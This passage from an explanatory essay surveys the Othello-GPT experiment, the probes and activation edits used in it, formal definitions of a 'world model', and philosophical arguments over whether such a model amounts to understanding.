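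The objection is that a list of legal moves already reveals much about the board, so a probe could partly reconstruct the board from the activations of any network that can find the legal moves. Editing the activations to change the probe's output might then only replace one list of legal moves with another, which would make the change in the predictions trivial.

The part of this objection about probes is less plausible late in the game. When four squares are still empty, there are at most 16 possible lists of legal moves, because each square is either legal or not, but the 60 discs on the board could have vastly more combinations of colours. A probe that had only the list to work from would do badly in such positions, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the best two-layer probes. The part about edits is harder to dismiss. Even if the activations contain the whole board, an edit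 could in principle work by changing whatever information they contain about legal moves. gjm was firmer in a later review of the post, judging the paper to be good evidence that even quite small networks can build internal models that "aren't just symbol-pushing". gjm did not extend this claim about world models to understanding.

In March 2023 Erich Grunewald used the experiment in *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post that objects to calling language models pattern matchers, look-up tables or stochastic parrots. The post is about what such models can do and sets aside whether they are conscious. Grunewald takes the Othello result to settle that some language models represent a world, leaving only the extent in question. For models trained on text, Grunewald cites some studies of colour and then says that there are probably world representations in them too, "because why wouldn't there be?",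 since they would help a model predict the next token efficiently.

Kenneth Li gave a similar reason when he told a journalist that the best way to compress a large set of game scripts is to work out the rule behind them. This gives reason to expect that training will tend to produce a world model where a network can find one and has no easier alternative. It can't establish that a given network has found one, and Brodjian and colleagues' results with simplified games suggest that networks take shortcuts when the rules allow them.

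Li's remark appeared in George Musser's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, published in Scientific American in May 2023, which went further than either forum post. Musser introduced the Othello study by writing that these systems "sometimes seem to achieve genuine understanding of what they have learned". He wrote that the network became "a nearly perfect player" and that the researchers thought it played roughly as a human does, keeping a board in its "mind's eye" to evaluate moves. The network was nearly perfect only at picking legal moves, and the version trained on random games would be a hopeless opponent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more guarded in the same article, calling GPT "certainly much more than a stochastic parrot" but doubting that its picture of the world was quite like a human's.

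The technology site The Decoder covered the Othello research twice and made stronger claims the second time. Its 2023 article, *Stochastic parrot or world model?*, retold the crow parable and reported that GPT models can learn world models and use them. It noted that the researchers had set aside the question of understanding, and it described moving from a board game to natural language as difficult. It suggested that if large models gave the same results, they might belong somewhere between stochastic parrots and real crows.

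Two years later, The Decoder made a broader claim in the headline *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*. In the new experiment, two Copenhagen researchers trained seven language models on Othello. The article concedes that the early results did not fully carry over to much larger models, but it presents the new experiment as relevant to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols become connected with things in the world. It says the models learn to associate a symbol such as "C3" with a particular place on the board.

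In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard present their result as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, and more generally to the claim that models trained on one kind of data can't solve symbol grounding problems. This is a bigger claim than Li and his co-authors made. One objection is that a network would learn the same structure whatever the squares were called. Learning how symbols relate to one another counts as grounding only if grounding doesn't also require a link to an actual board.

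In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, the philosophers Gomes and Shyam (2024) also use the result to argue against two slogans, that language models are stochastic parrots and that they "can only predict next-tokens". They describe Othello-GPT as a large language model and cite it as evidence that such models develop world models. Their main argument is about knowledge and doesn't depend on understanding. They define knowledge as justified true belief and hold that it needs no direct experience of its object, since people know about viruses and quarks only through instruments and chains of inference. They think an octopus that overheard enough true reports about the islands might come to know about them.

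This is an alternative to Ng's argument, but Othello-GPT contributes little to it. Gomes and Shyam point out that people have learned new strategies in chess and Go from game-playing AI, and they suggest that the same might happen with a model trained on Othello, but a network trained on random legal moves has no strategy for people to learn. They also say in their abstract that defeating the slogans implies nothing positive about what current AI can do, yet they conclude that AI systems do possess a form of knowledge. That conclusion depends much more on their account of knowledge than on the experiment.

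By 2025, some of the press coverage had become more skeptical. In September, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* said that world models had seemed a convenient explanation for the surprising abilities of chatbots. Its examples included playing Othello, which it said the models had not been explicitly trained to do, although Othello-GPT was trained only for Othello. The article names Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah as experts who had found it obvious that a language model contained a small-scale model of reality. It then reports that researchers looking for a coherent Othello board find a "bag of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb, instead. An online encyclopedia's entry on "stochastic parrot" still gives the earlier account, that Othello-GPT supports the idea that large language models have a world model, though it does not claim that they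 understand.

### The premises in dispute

Most critics have accepted the experiment but disputed what people infer from it. Three months after Ng's letter, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) called the result "a fascinating proof of principle" in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper.) She agreed that language-model training can produce a useful internal representation of a simple world. But she saw a "chasm" between Othello and a claim by Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a network trained to predict text learns about people and "their hopes, dreams, and motivations". Ng's fourth premise depends on much the same extrapolation from Othello.

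Mitchell also thought that Othello-GPT fell short even at Othello. A humanlike model of the game would include the rules, support reasoning about strategy, cope with moves unlike those in training, adapt to new versions of the game and help the system explain its decisions. Some of these demands are unfair to this network. It was trained on random games, which contain no strategy, and it can't explain anything because its only tokens are squares. Coping with unfamiliar situations is a better test, and the edits to boards that no legal game can reach are some evidence that the network passes it.

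Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes the Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models. She recalls that the first paper impressed Ng and Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, but not her, because the two-layer probes might have computed the board state themselves. She reconsidered after Neel Nanda succeeded with linear probes. She and some collaborators then tried to disprove the finding and failed. She now accepts that the network's record of the board affects its predictions and matters to its task. She still doubts that the record is abstract or efficient in the way a person's mental model would be, and she finds no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models.

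The premise about text-trained models has been disputed more strongly. In October 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Muddles about Models* in reply to researchers who had decoded the rough locations of cities from a language model and called the result a literal world model. The essay isn't about Othello, but it includes a test that also applies to Othello-GPT. The decoded map put some North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and Marcus's collaborator Ernie Davis asked whether the model would use those wrong positions when asked for the distance between two cities. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that it wouldn't. If he is right, researchers can extract the map but the model doesn't use it. The Othello edits come close to passing a test of this kind, since changing the recorded board changes the predictions. Ng's letter contains no comparable evidence for a model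 trained on text.

People on both sides of the debate link world models with understanding. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes the researcher Keyon Vafa as watching for evidence that AI systems reliably have consistent world models, "in other words, that they understand". Vafa disagrees with Ng about the facts, because he thinks the world models of current language models are lacking. But the article, much as Ng does, treats whether a system has a world model and whether it understands as the same question. Anyone who accepts this can hope to settle whether a language model understands by measuring how good its world model is.

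Others deny that having a world model amounts to understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that world models are inadequate for assessing claims that AI understands as humans do. Bender and Koller's definition ties understanding to the speaker's intent, so a model could represent the world very accurately and still understand nothing that anyone says to it. More experiments on activations wouldn't resolve this disagreement because, as Ng himself acknowledges, there is no agreed test of understanding.

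## What counts as a world model

Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell drew different conclusions from the same experiment, partly because they expect different things of a world model. For Mitchell, a humanlike model of Othello would include the rules and support reasoning about strategy. In the original paper, a record of the board that people can read was enough. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term lacks a precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, tried to supply one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), after witnessing heated conversations in which it was unclear what people disagreed about.

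### The original definition

In 2022, Li and colleagues described world models as "understandable models of the process producing the sequences they are trained on". For the random games used to train Othello-GPT, that process was a program that tracked the board and chose among the legal moves. A model of this process could be just a record of the current board, or it could also include the rule for updating the board after each move. In the original experiments, Li and colleagues looked for a record of the current board and found one.

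Nanda and colleagues later found some evidence about the updating as well. A simple probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers edited the activations to remove one of these flips, the network's predictions mostly matched the board without it, with 0.49 errors per case compared with 1.69 without the edit. But the network can't update the board one move at a time, as the program does, because a 60-move game would need about 60 layers and it has eight. Othello-GPT therefore fits the 2022 definition if a record of the board is enough, but only partly if a model of a process has to reproduce its steps.

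### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ask whether a network's computation passes through a simplified picture of the world. Their definition has five ingredients:

| Symbol | General meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Games in progress, with their boards |
| X | The network's input | Lists of moves |
| Z | Activations partway through | The numbers after a chosen layer, for every move so far |
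| Y | The network's output | Scores for the 60 possible next moves |
| M | The candidate world model | 64 squares, each with one of three states |

Several functions connect them. The function α turns a game into its list of moves, f₁ stands for the layers up to the chosen one, and f₂ for the layers after it. φ₁ gives the board of a game directly, as a person looking at it would, and g is a probe that gives a board from the activations. The activations contain the world model M if, for every game w,

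φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Looking at the board should give the same answer as writing down the moves, running the first part of the network on them and applying the probe. Real networks make mistakes, so a close match is enough.

This equation is too easy to satisfy if g can be any function. A network that merely copied its input would then have a world model, because g could be a complete Othello program that works out the board from any record of the moves in the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. A common choice for g is the class of linear functions, which only take weighted sums.

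They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function h can read it straight from the input, that is, if there is no such h for which

h(x) = g(f₁(x)) for every input x.

Data can contain a model of the world before any network processes it. For example, a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that if a smoothly changing system has n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct its whole state, so finding that state inside a network trained on such readings would show little about the network.

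Under this condition, the network's record of disc colours counts as learned, but its record of empty squares does not. Whether a square is empty is a linear function of the moves, as Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2022, because it depends only on whether the square's name has appeared in the list. A disc's colour depends on whether the disc has been flipped, and that depends on a combination of other discs, which no weighted sum of the moves can capture.

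A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. Formally, no simple function h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z) for all activations z, where f₂ computes the output from the activations and g extracts the world model from them. If such an h existed, the task itself would force the network to encode the world model. Othello-GPT's record of the board is emergent because late in a game there are vastly more possible boards than possible lists of legal moves, so the list doesn't determine the board.

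The remaining conditions concern whether the network uses the model. M is "causally complete" if it fully determines the output, meaning that some function φ₂ satisfies

φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z).

It is "causal" in a weaker sense if it determines some aspect of the output that varies from case to case, such as which moves score highest. If k picks out that aspect, the condition is φ₂(g(z)) = k(f₂(z)).

On activations from ordinary games, the weaker equation could hold even if the network kept a record of the board but found legal moves without using it. The rules of Othello, applied to that unused record, would still give the moves that the network rates highest. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest checking the equation on activations that no input produces. The edits to unreachable boards did this, and Othello-GPT's predictions followed the edited board almost perfectly, so its world model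 is causal. The networks trained on simplified games give no comparable evidence, because their predictions did not follow such edits.

Causal completeness is a much stronger claim, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't make it for Othello-GPT. In an appendix they write that the network also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". They treat an approximate fit to their definition as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a system's behaviour. They suspect that the most anyone can find in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model, which operates for only some inputs.

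Their definition concerns what happens inside a network, so a look-up table would not qualify even if it correctly predicted every position in noughts and crosses. But the automaton-based definition used by Keyon Vafa and colleagues depends only on a model's outputs.

### Stricter senses

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a world model usually covers both the state of the environment and what each action would do to it. The system can then compare actions before taking one. Some cognitive scientists ask for a probabilistic causal model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a very strong meaning of the term, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

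Othello-GPT has a small part of what these senses require. If someone adds C4 to a list of moves, the network computes the resulting board, so in a way it predicts the effect of any legal move. But the person has to supply the move. The experiments give no evidence that the network tries out moves internally before making a prediction, and training on random games did not reward doing so, since no move was better than any other. There is also no evidence that it plans or could use its record of the board to plan.

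In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner define a world model as an internal representation of the world that allows a language model to process and produce language consistent with real-world knowledge and dynamics. They consider the Othello studies "tentative evidence" that networks of this type can acquire such models, "at least in toy domains". This assessment relies on an analogy that treats Othello moves as language and the game as the real world.

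### Could the probe have computed the board?

Every favourable verdict so far assumes that the probe reads the board from the network rather than working it out itself. Millière and Buckner illustrate the worry with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might decode the word they spelled from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represented the word. The worry is especially serious for Othello because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could recover the board from any activations that preserved the moves.

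The same probe does much worse on an untrained network, but this only partly answers the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board state. Training might have put the information about past moves into a form that makes the board easier to calculate, with the probe still doing the rest of the calculation.

The edits to the activations better answer the objection that the probe, not the network, assembles the board. If the probe had built the board from information the network didn't use, there would be no reason to expect that changing this information until the probe reported a different board would make the network produce the legal moves for that board. However, gjm raised the possibility on LessWrong that the edits merely replace one list of legal moves with another.

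Nanda and colleagues weakened both worries by labelling discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the two-layer probe's accuracy with the old labels.

The two sets of labels differ only in that "mine" and "yours" depend on whose turn it is. After the moves E3 and D3 in the worked position, the disc on D3 is white and Black is about to move, so D3 is "yours". If Black then plays C5, the discs on D4 and D5 flip. D3 is still white, but it becomes "mine" because White is now about to move. D5 has changed from white to black and is still "yours".

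A little arithmetic shows why a linear probe can't convert one set of labels into the other. For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, c, in all four cases. If the activations record m and t separately, a linear probe can read each of them but can't combine them into c, while a two-layer probe can. The sceptics were therefore probably right that the original probe computed something, but it may have computed only this product, which involves none of the rules of Othello.

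The linear probe is also much too limited to work out flips for itself. A flip requires several facts to be true together, such as an unbroken line of opposing discs with the right disc at its end, and a weighted sum can't check for such a combination. Linear probes do gain some power from having 512 numbers to work with. But a probe strong enough to compute the board from the moves should have succeeded with black and white too, and the same kind of probe failed at that on the same network. (Nanda and colleagues' figure for an untrained network, at most 37%, is a poor baseline, because naming each square's most common state would be right 61.8% of the time. The record that ignores flips, at about 80%, is a fairer comparison.)

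The new relative labels suit the game because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A network that uses these labels can therefore apply one set of rules to both sides. Nanda and colleagues also found that some components of the network take information only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's. They describe the earlier choice of black and white labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

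Linear probes also made the edits simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the original method, and erasing a disc left only 0.02. For a given square and layer, the vector points in the same direction whatever the position, but which moves should become legal or illegal depends on the surrounding discs. Changing D3 to black in the worked position should make C2 illegal and D6 legal, while the same change in another position would affect other moves. One direction can't contain a different list of legal moves for every position, so the later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board. This is hard to explain if the edits only swap one list of moves for another.

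Even a successful linear probe is not enough to show that a network has a world model without experiments that edit its internal representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that its probe worked even on a network with a single layer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the same research found that shallow networks don't use the board information when they predict moves, while deeper ones do.

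### Representation or look-up table?

Yetman considers the main alternative to internal representation, a look-up table that pairs inputs with stored outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12. Similarly, a network that had only stored continuations should have failed on games withheld from its training, but Othello-GPT did not.

One objection is that the table might be approximate. A crude English–French translator could sort words by the pairs of letters they contain, and so translate "kitty" as *chaton* because it resembles "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups such a system sorts its inputs into represent features of those inputs. The writer Ted Chiang compares a language model to a blurry, compressed copy of the web. Yetman similarly replies that compression may be how a network comes to form representations.

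These replies defend a weaker claim than that Othello-GPT has a world model. A network that grouped lists of moves by their similarities would represent features of the lists, but it might have no record of the board. Yetman can accept this because he doesn't take a position on what language models represent. He also denies that behaviour alone can show whether a system uses representations. In his example, a driver who collects her children from school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, or she may have followed a rule such as taking every right turn. His case that Othello-GPT uses representations therefore rests on Nanda and colleagues' probes and edits as well as on the withheld games.

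Some philosophers add that a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Yetman rejects this requirement, but Othello-GPT appears to meet it. After researchers edit its activations, they record a disc as "mine" when the previous moves imply that it is "yours", and the model predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were "mine".

### A board or an abstract structure?

It is harder to say what the network represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the idea that an internal structure represents an external one if the relations within the first mirror those within the second. This condition alone is far too easy to meet. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude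 that the frog represents asteroids.

Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and its success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. The system's training determines what its task is. Training on text alone rewards probable continuations. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw", a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw". Further training on human ratings can reward answers for being true, which gives a model a task that involves the world.

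Othello-GPT clearly has some internal structure that matches the board. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that had to build all of them from shared parts. It has a list of numbers rₛ for each square s and another list f꜀ for each state c, and it computes a table B from the activations. Its score for state c on square s is

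rₛᵀ B f꜀.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with a little over half as many parameters as the linear one. In Lee and colleagues' three-dimensional plot, the lists for the 64 squares formed a saddle-shaped surface, with one curve following the rows and another the columns. Edits made through the probe left almost no errors, although the researchers tried many edit strengths for each test case, which makes success easier.

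The saddle shape looks like a map of the board, but to pass Williams's test, the network must use the spatial relations that the shape displays. The edits changed the states of squares but not their arrangement, so they did not test this. Neighbouring squares also often hold discs of the same colour, and that alone might make their lists of numbers similar. The predictions are better evidence that the network uses spatial relations, because each one depends mainly on the squares in line with the proposed move.

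The success condition seems to hold too. Othello-GPT's task is to predict moves, and when researchers change its record of the board so that it no longer matches the real one, its predictions become wrong for the actual game. It is still difficult to show that the board explains the network's success better than some rival structure in the sequences does. Williams proposes strengthening or weakening the network's match to each structure separately to see which matters more. This can work for capital cities, because "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra". In random Othello games, however, the board determines which moves can follow, so the structure of the sequences almost coincides with that of the board.

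Two cases help distinguish a network that represents the board from one that tracks only the statistics it needs to predict moves. The network's predictions fit even boards that no legal game can reach, which favours the view that it represents the board. Late in a game, however, the colours of many discs no longer affect any future move. A network that tracked only what it needed for prediction could ignore them, and Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate near the end. They leave open whether the network stops keeping a perfect record of the board because it has other ways to find legal moves, or because it fails to compute one.

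Even a perfect match would not establish which square each part of the network's record represents. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn and after a reflection across either diagonal, and these symmetries exchange the four opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. The games alone therefore allow four equally good ways to map the record onto a board. Only the convention about which token names which square distinguishes one from the others.

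In this sense Othello-GPT represents an abstract structure that a board shares. That limitation matters less for a game than for a physical object, because anything with the right structure is a game of Othello, whether it is played with discs, on a screen or by post. The 20 million random games were played in a computer program without physical discs, so there was nothing more concrete for the network to represent. By contrast, a system could capture every relation between the word "coconut" and other words and still not be connected to the fruit.

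The surface-statistics hypothesis fails on either reading, since even an abstract record of the position is more than correlations among moves. The choice between readings also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It does matter to Yuan and Søgaard's claim about symbol grounding, because a structure that fits the board in four ways doesn't by itself attach a symbol to a place. A similar result for a text-trained model would be limited in the same way. It might show that the model had recovered how things in the world are related, but researchers would need a further argument, such as Williams's about training on human ratings, that the model's internal states are about those things.

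| Definition | What it requires | Does Othello-GPT meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | An understandable model of the process behind the sequences | Yes for the state of the board, only partly for the steps that update it |
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg: learned | A simple probe finds the board in the activations, and no equally simple function finds it in the moves | Yes for colours, no for which squares are empty |
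| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg: emergent | No simple function finds the board in the output | Yes |
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg: causal | The recorded board determines some aspect of the output | Yes, to a good approximation |
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg: causally complete | The recorded board determines the whole output | Not established, and the network's other heuristics count against it |
| Reinforcement learning | A model of states and actions that the system can use to plan | No evidence of planning |
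| *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* | A representation of the world that keeps language consistent with it | Tentatively, with a game in place of the world |
| Yetman: representation | Usable information that helps to produce robust behaviour | Yes |
| Williams: content about the world | A structural match that explains success at the task | Probably for the structure of the game, not for physical discs |

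## Whether having a world model amounts to understanding

Andrew Ng assumes in his letter that if Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict legal moves, this amounts to understanding. Several philosophers and computer scientists have since examined whether it does, mostly without disputing the experiment.

### The board record as a kind of understanding

The most detailed case in favour comes from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from an idea common among philosophers of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects:

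| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | Part of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures |
| State-of-the-world | Separate things and properties, in the way that facts happen to connect them | Marie Curie was a physicist |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that generates them all | A small network does sums by a general method instead of a stored table |

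The example of principled understanding is a network that Neel Nanda and others trained to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network got the training examples right but did badly on new ones, as if it had stored a table of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it turned each number a into a rotation of a/113 of a full circle and combined the two rotations. Moving 55 steps and then 71 steps around a circle of 113 steps ends at step 13, which is the remainder. The change happened only when training also penalised large internal settings, which favours compact methods over long lists of stored answers.

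Beckmann and Queloz credit Othello-GPT with a dynamic form of state-of-the-world understanding. A model can learn a static fact, such as Curie's profession, once in training, but the board changes during a game, so the network has to work out the current facts again for each list of moves. They don't credit it with principled understanding, which requires a compact method. One short rule determines every legal move in Othello, but they cite evidence that the network relies partly on many local rules.

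Beckmann and Queloz also answer a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. Jet streams form in the climate model's simulated air, and a classifier could find them there, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board in Othello-GPT is more than something an outsider can find, because a linear probe can read it, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and edits to it change the network's predictions. To support the point about neighbours, they used linear probes to repeat Li and colleagues' analysis of the board's layout, and found a clearer grid. They are cautious about this result because they didn't check whether the network uses the layout, and because Li and colleagues had found a fainter, more jumbled board even with probes of randomly scrambled moves.

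These replies are good evidence that the network represents the board, but they don't establish that representing a board amounts to understanding it. An ordinary Othello program, of the kind students write as an exercise, stores the 64 squares in an ordered grid that anyone can read, and changing a stored disc changes which moves the program allows. It passes all three tests at least as well as Othello-GPT does, but few people would say that it understands Othello.

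Beckmann and Queloz could accept that the program has state-of-the-world understanding, but then the term would mean little more than keeping accurate records and using them. Or they could say that understanding has to be learned, since their definitions describe what a model comes to do in training, whereas a programmer gave the program its board. This second answer fits their account better, but it makes understanding depend on a system's history. If someone entered all of Othello-GPT's weights by hand, the copy would behave exactly like the original, yet on this view it might lack the original's understanding.

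The category also fits Othello a little awkwardly. Beckmann and Queloz reserve it for contingent facts, which could have been otherwise. The players could have chosen different moves, but once they have chosen, the rules allow only one board. Working out that board is more like doing arithmetic than like learning Curie's profession, which nobody could deduce. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as their main case study of representation in a network, but they raise a related doubt. They point out that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, which permits some sequences and excludes others. A model of such rules may therefore be weak evidence that networks can represent physical causes.

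Beckmann and Queloz go further and claim that Othello-GPT grasps the board as a system of related facts. Their evidence is that squares with no effect on which moves are legal still affect the predictions of the network trained on championship games. But that network represents the board much less accurately than the one trained on random games, and those squares might affect its predictions only because they correlate with what experts tend to play next.

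They acknowledge the result's limits, calling it a "fruit fly" experiment because Othello is a closed game with 64 squares and no hidden information, whereas the wider world is open-ended and noisy. They also describe the network's understanding as uneven, since its use of the board seems to falter in the last moves of a game. They favour one of the explanations that Nanda and colleagues had left open, that simpler rules take over as the board fills up. In their view, language models in general mix good methods with poor ones, so a model may have some understanding of a subject and still not deserve the trust people would give a person who understood it.

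### Tracking a situation without explaining it

Gupta and Pruthi agree that a world model is a real advance on surface correlations, but they deny that it is enough for human-level understanding. They argue only that finding a world model in a system wouldn't establish that it understands, not that AI can't understand. By a world model they mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They credit Othello-GPT with simulating both states and changes, which is rather generous, because the evidence that it models how the board updates is only partial.

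They use three cases from earlier writers in which someone could track every state and still miss something important. They decline to define understanding because philosophers have no agreed definition.

The first is a computer made of dominoes, imagined by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel round the network repeatedly. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lays 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The falling dominoes test one possible divisor after another. If any divides 641, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch"; otherwise, one runs down a "prime stretch". Suppose an onlooker asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A complete record of the dominoes would show that its neighbours never fell, which is a true answer. The better answer is that 641 is prime,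 a fact that no individual domino's state contains.

In Othello, there is mostly no gap between describing the board and explaining why a move is legal. In the worked position, C2 is legal because the white disc on D3 stands between it and the black disc on E4. That fact about the board fully explains the move's legality, so a network that tracks the board and applies the rule captures the whole explanation.

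A corner disc, which no later move can flip, is a closer parallel to the domino. Someone who only tracked the squares through one game could report that the opponent never trapped it. The explanation is that a disc flips only when it lies between two others on a straight line, and every line through a corner ends there. Othello-GPT may well record corner discs correctly, but the probes and edits don't show whether it represents any disc as permanently safe.

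Gupta and Pruthi's next case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Otherwise the steps seem "engendered by caprice". A modern example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Each step is fairly easy to check, but many mathematicians who can check them all struggle to understand the proof. They can't pick out the crucial step or say why anyone would have thought of it.

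A list of Othello moves resembles a proof in that the rules must permit each step given the earlier ones. Othello-GPT is good at identifying legal moves, but a person can check every step of a proof without understanding why the steps come in that order. This objection applies only to the network trained on championship games, because experts choose their moves for reasons, while the order of moves in the random games has no reason behind it. The championship network has learned something about which moves experts prefer, but the experiments don't establish that it represents what the experts were trying to achieve.

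The last case is the physicist Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons keep to certain fixed orbits and emit light when they jump inward. Bohr proposed this odd arrangement to solve the problem of why atoms emit light only at distinct frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper held that someone who can picture the orbits but has never heard of this problem doesn't understand the theory as a solution to it. The comparison with Othello is loose, because the rules of a game don't solve a scientific problem. But the game does have a goal, which is to finish with more discs than the opponent. Nobody gave Othello-GPT the result of a game, so it could track the board perfectly without representing either side as winning.

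One could reply to Gupta and Pruthi by adding "this number is prime" or "this disc is safe" to the states that a world model tracks. They answer that if states can include any abstraction, no failure of understanding could ever count against the theory, because a defender could always add another state. The theory would then amount to putting the understanding into the states by hand.

This is a fair criticism of the general claim that understanding consists in having a world model. It has less force against particular additions, because researchers can test them. They could train a probe to detect safe discs in a network trained on expert games, edit the representation it finds, and see whether the network's preferred moves change. If they did, that would be evidence that the network represented the explanatory fact as well as the discs' colours. Gupta and Pruthi would then have identified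 something to look for in networks rather than a permanent limit on world models.

### Using a map and making one

A network whose record included safe discs might still be unable to learn anything new. Wu (2026) claims in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a system may have a meaningful representation that affects what it does, draw new conclusions from that representation, and still be unable to acquire another of the same kind.

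The main example has six places, A to F, some of them joined by passages. Six places form 15 pairs, so a complete map is a list of 15 yes-or-no entries, one for whether each pair is joined by a passage. Two systems have the same accurate map and search it in the same way. They start at one place, check every place one passage away, then every place two passages away, and so on until they reach the destination.

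Wu does not specify the layout, so suppose that the passages form a single line from A through B, C, D and E to F. Both systems answer that no passage joins A directly to F, that a traveller can still get from A to F, and that the shortest route uses five passages. Both work out the routes from the map instead of looking them up in a list of answers, and they may find some that the mapmaker never considered.

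Both systems now receive fifteen reports about a different network joining the same six places, one for each possible passage. In this network, a passage does join A directly to F. One system uses the reports to fill in a new map and answers that the shortest route from A to F uses one passage. The other keeps its old map and still answers five, because it has no procedure for turning reports into a map.

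No question about the old map could have revealed this difference. Wu's notation makes the reason clear. Let v(r, x) be the answer that a system with map r gives to question x, and let U(r, d) be the map that it has after receiving observations d. Both systems start with the same map r₀ and the same v, so each of them answers every question x about the old map with

v(r₀, x).

They differ only in U. For the system that can't learn,

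U(r, d) = r for all observations d,

while for the other, U(r, d) is the map that the observations describe. Questions about the old map never involve U, so even a test that asked all of them would reveal nothing about it.

Wu also distinguishes between learning a category from a description and learning it from examples. Suppose a device can have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and one of six possible rules defines the category. A system told the rule "a charge, and either a trigger or a gate" might apply it correctly to all sixteen combinations of features. The same system might be unable to find the rule from labelled examples, even though six well-chosen examples are enough to identify it.

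To apply this to Othello-GPT, we have to specify which system has the ability. The network and its training procedure together acquired a record of the board from examples of play. The trained network alone is a different system, because its internal settings no longer change. Wu adds that fixed settings don't rule out learning, since some networks can pick up a pattern from examples in their input. The probes and edits don't show whether Othello-GPT could infer a changed rule from a list of moves played under it, so finding out would take another experiment.

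Wu accepts Ng's claim in a limited sense. If "understanding the world" means having a record of the board and using it to predict moves, the edits support the claim within Othello. If it also means inferring the rules of another game, choosing what to observe in order to learn them, or retaining the result, the claim needs further evidence. Wu objects only that Ng's phrase leaves open whether Othello-GPT could do these things, and doesn't accuse Ng of asserting that it could.

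This argument is sound, but it shows only that one ability doesn't guarantee another, and Wu says it gives no reason to think that any actual network is like the system that can't learn. Most people who use maps couldn't survey a coastline, but that doesn't mean they don't understand maps. Likewise, if Othello-GPT couldn't learn a second game, that wouldn't show that it fails to understand the first. The distinction is still useful because critics often treat the two abilities as one. Melanie Mitchell, for example, counts adapting to new versions of Othello as part of having a humanlike model of the game, while Wu considers it a different ability that researchers should test for separately.

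### Understanding as a useful description

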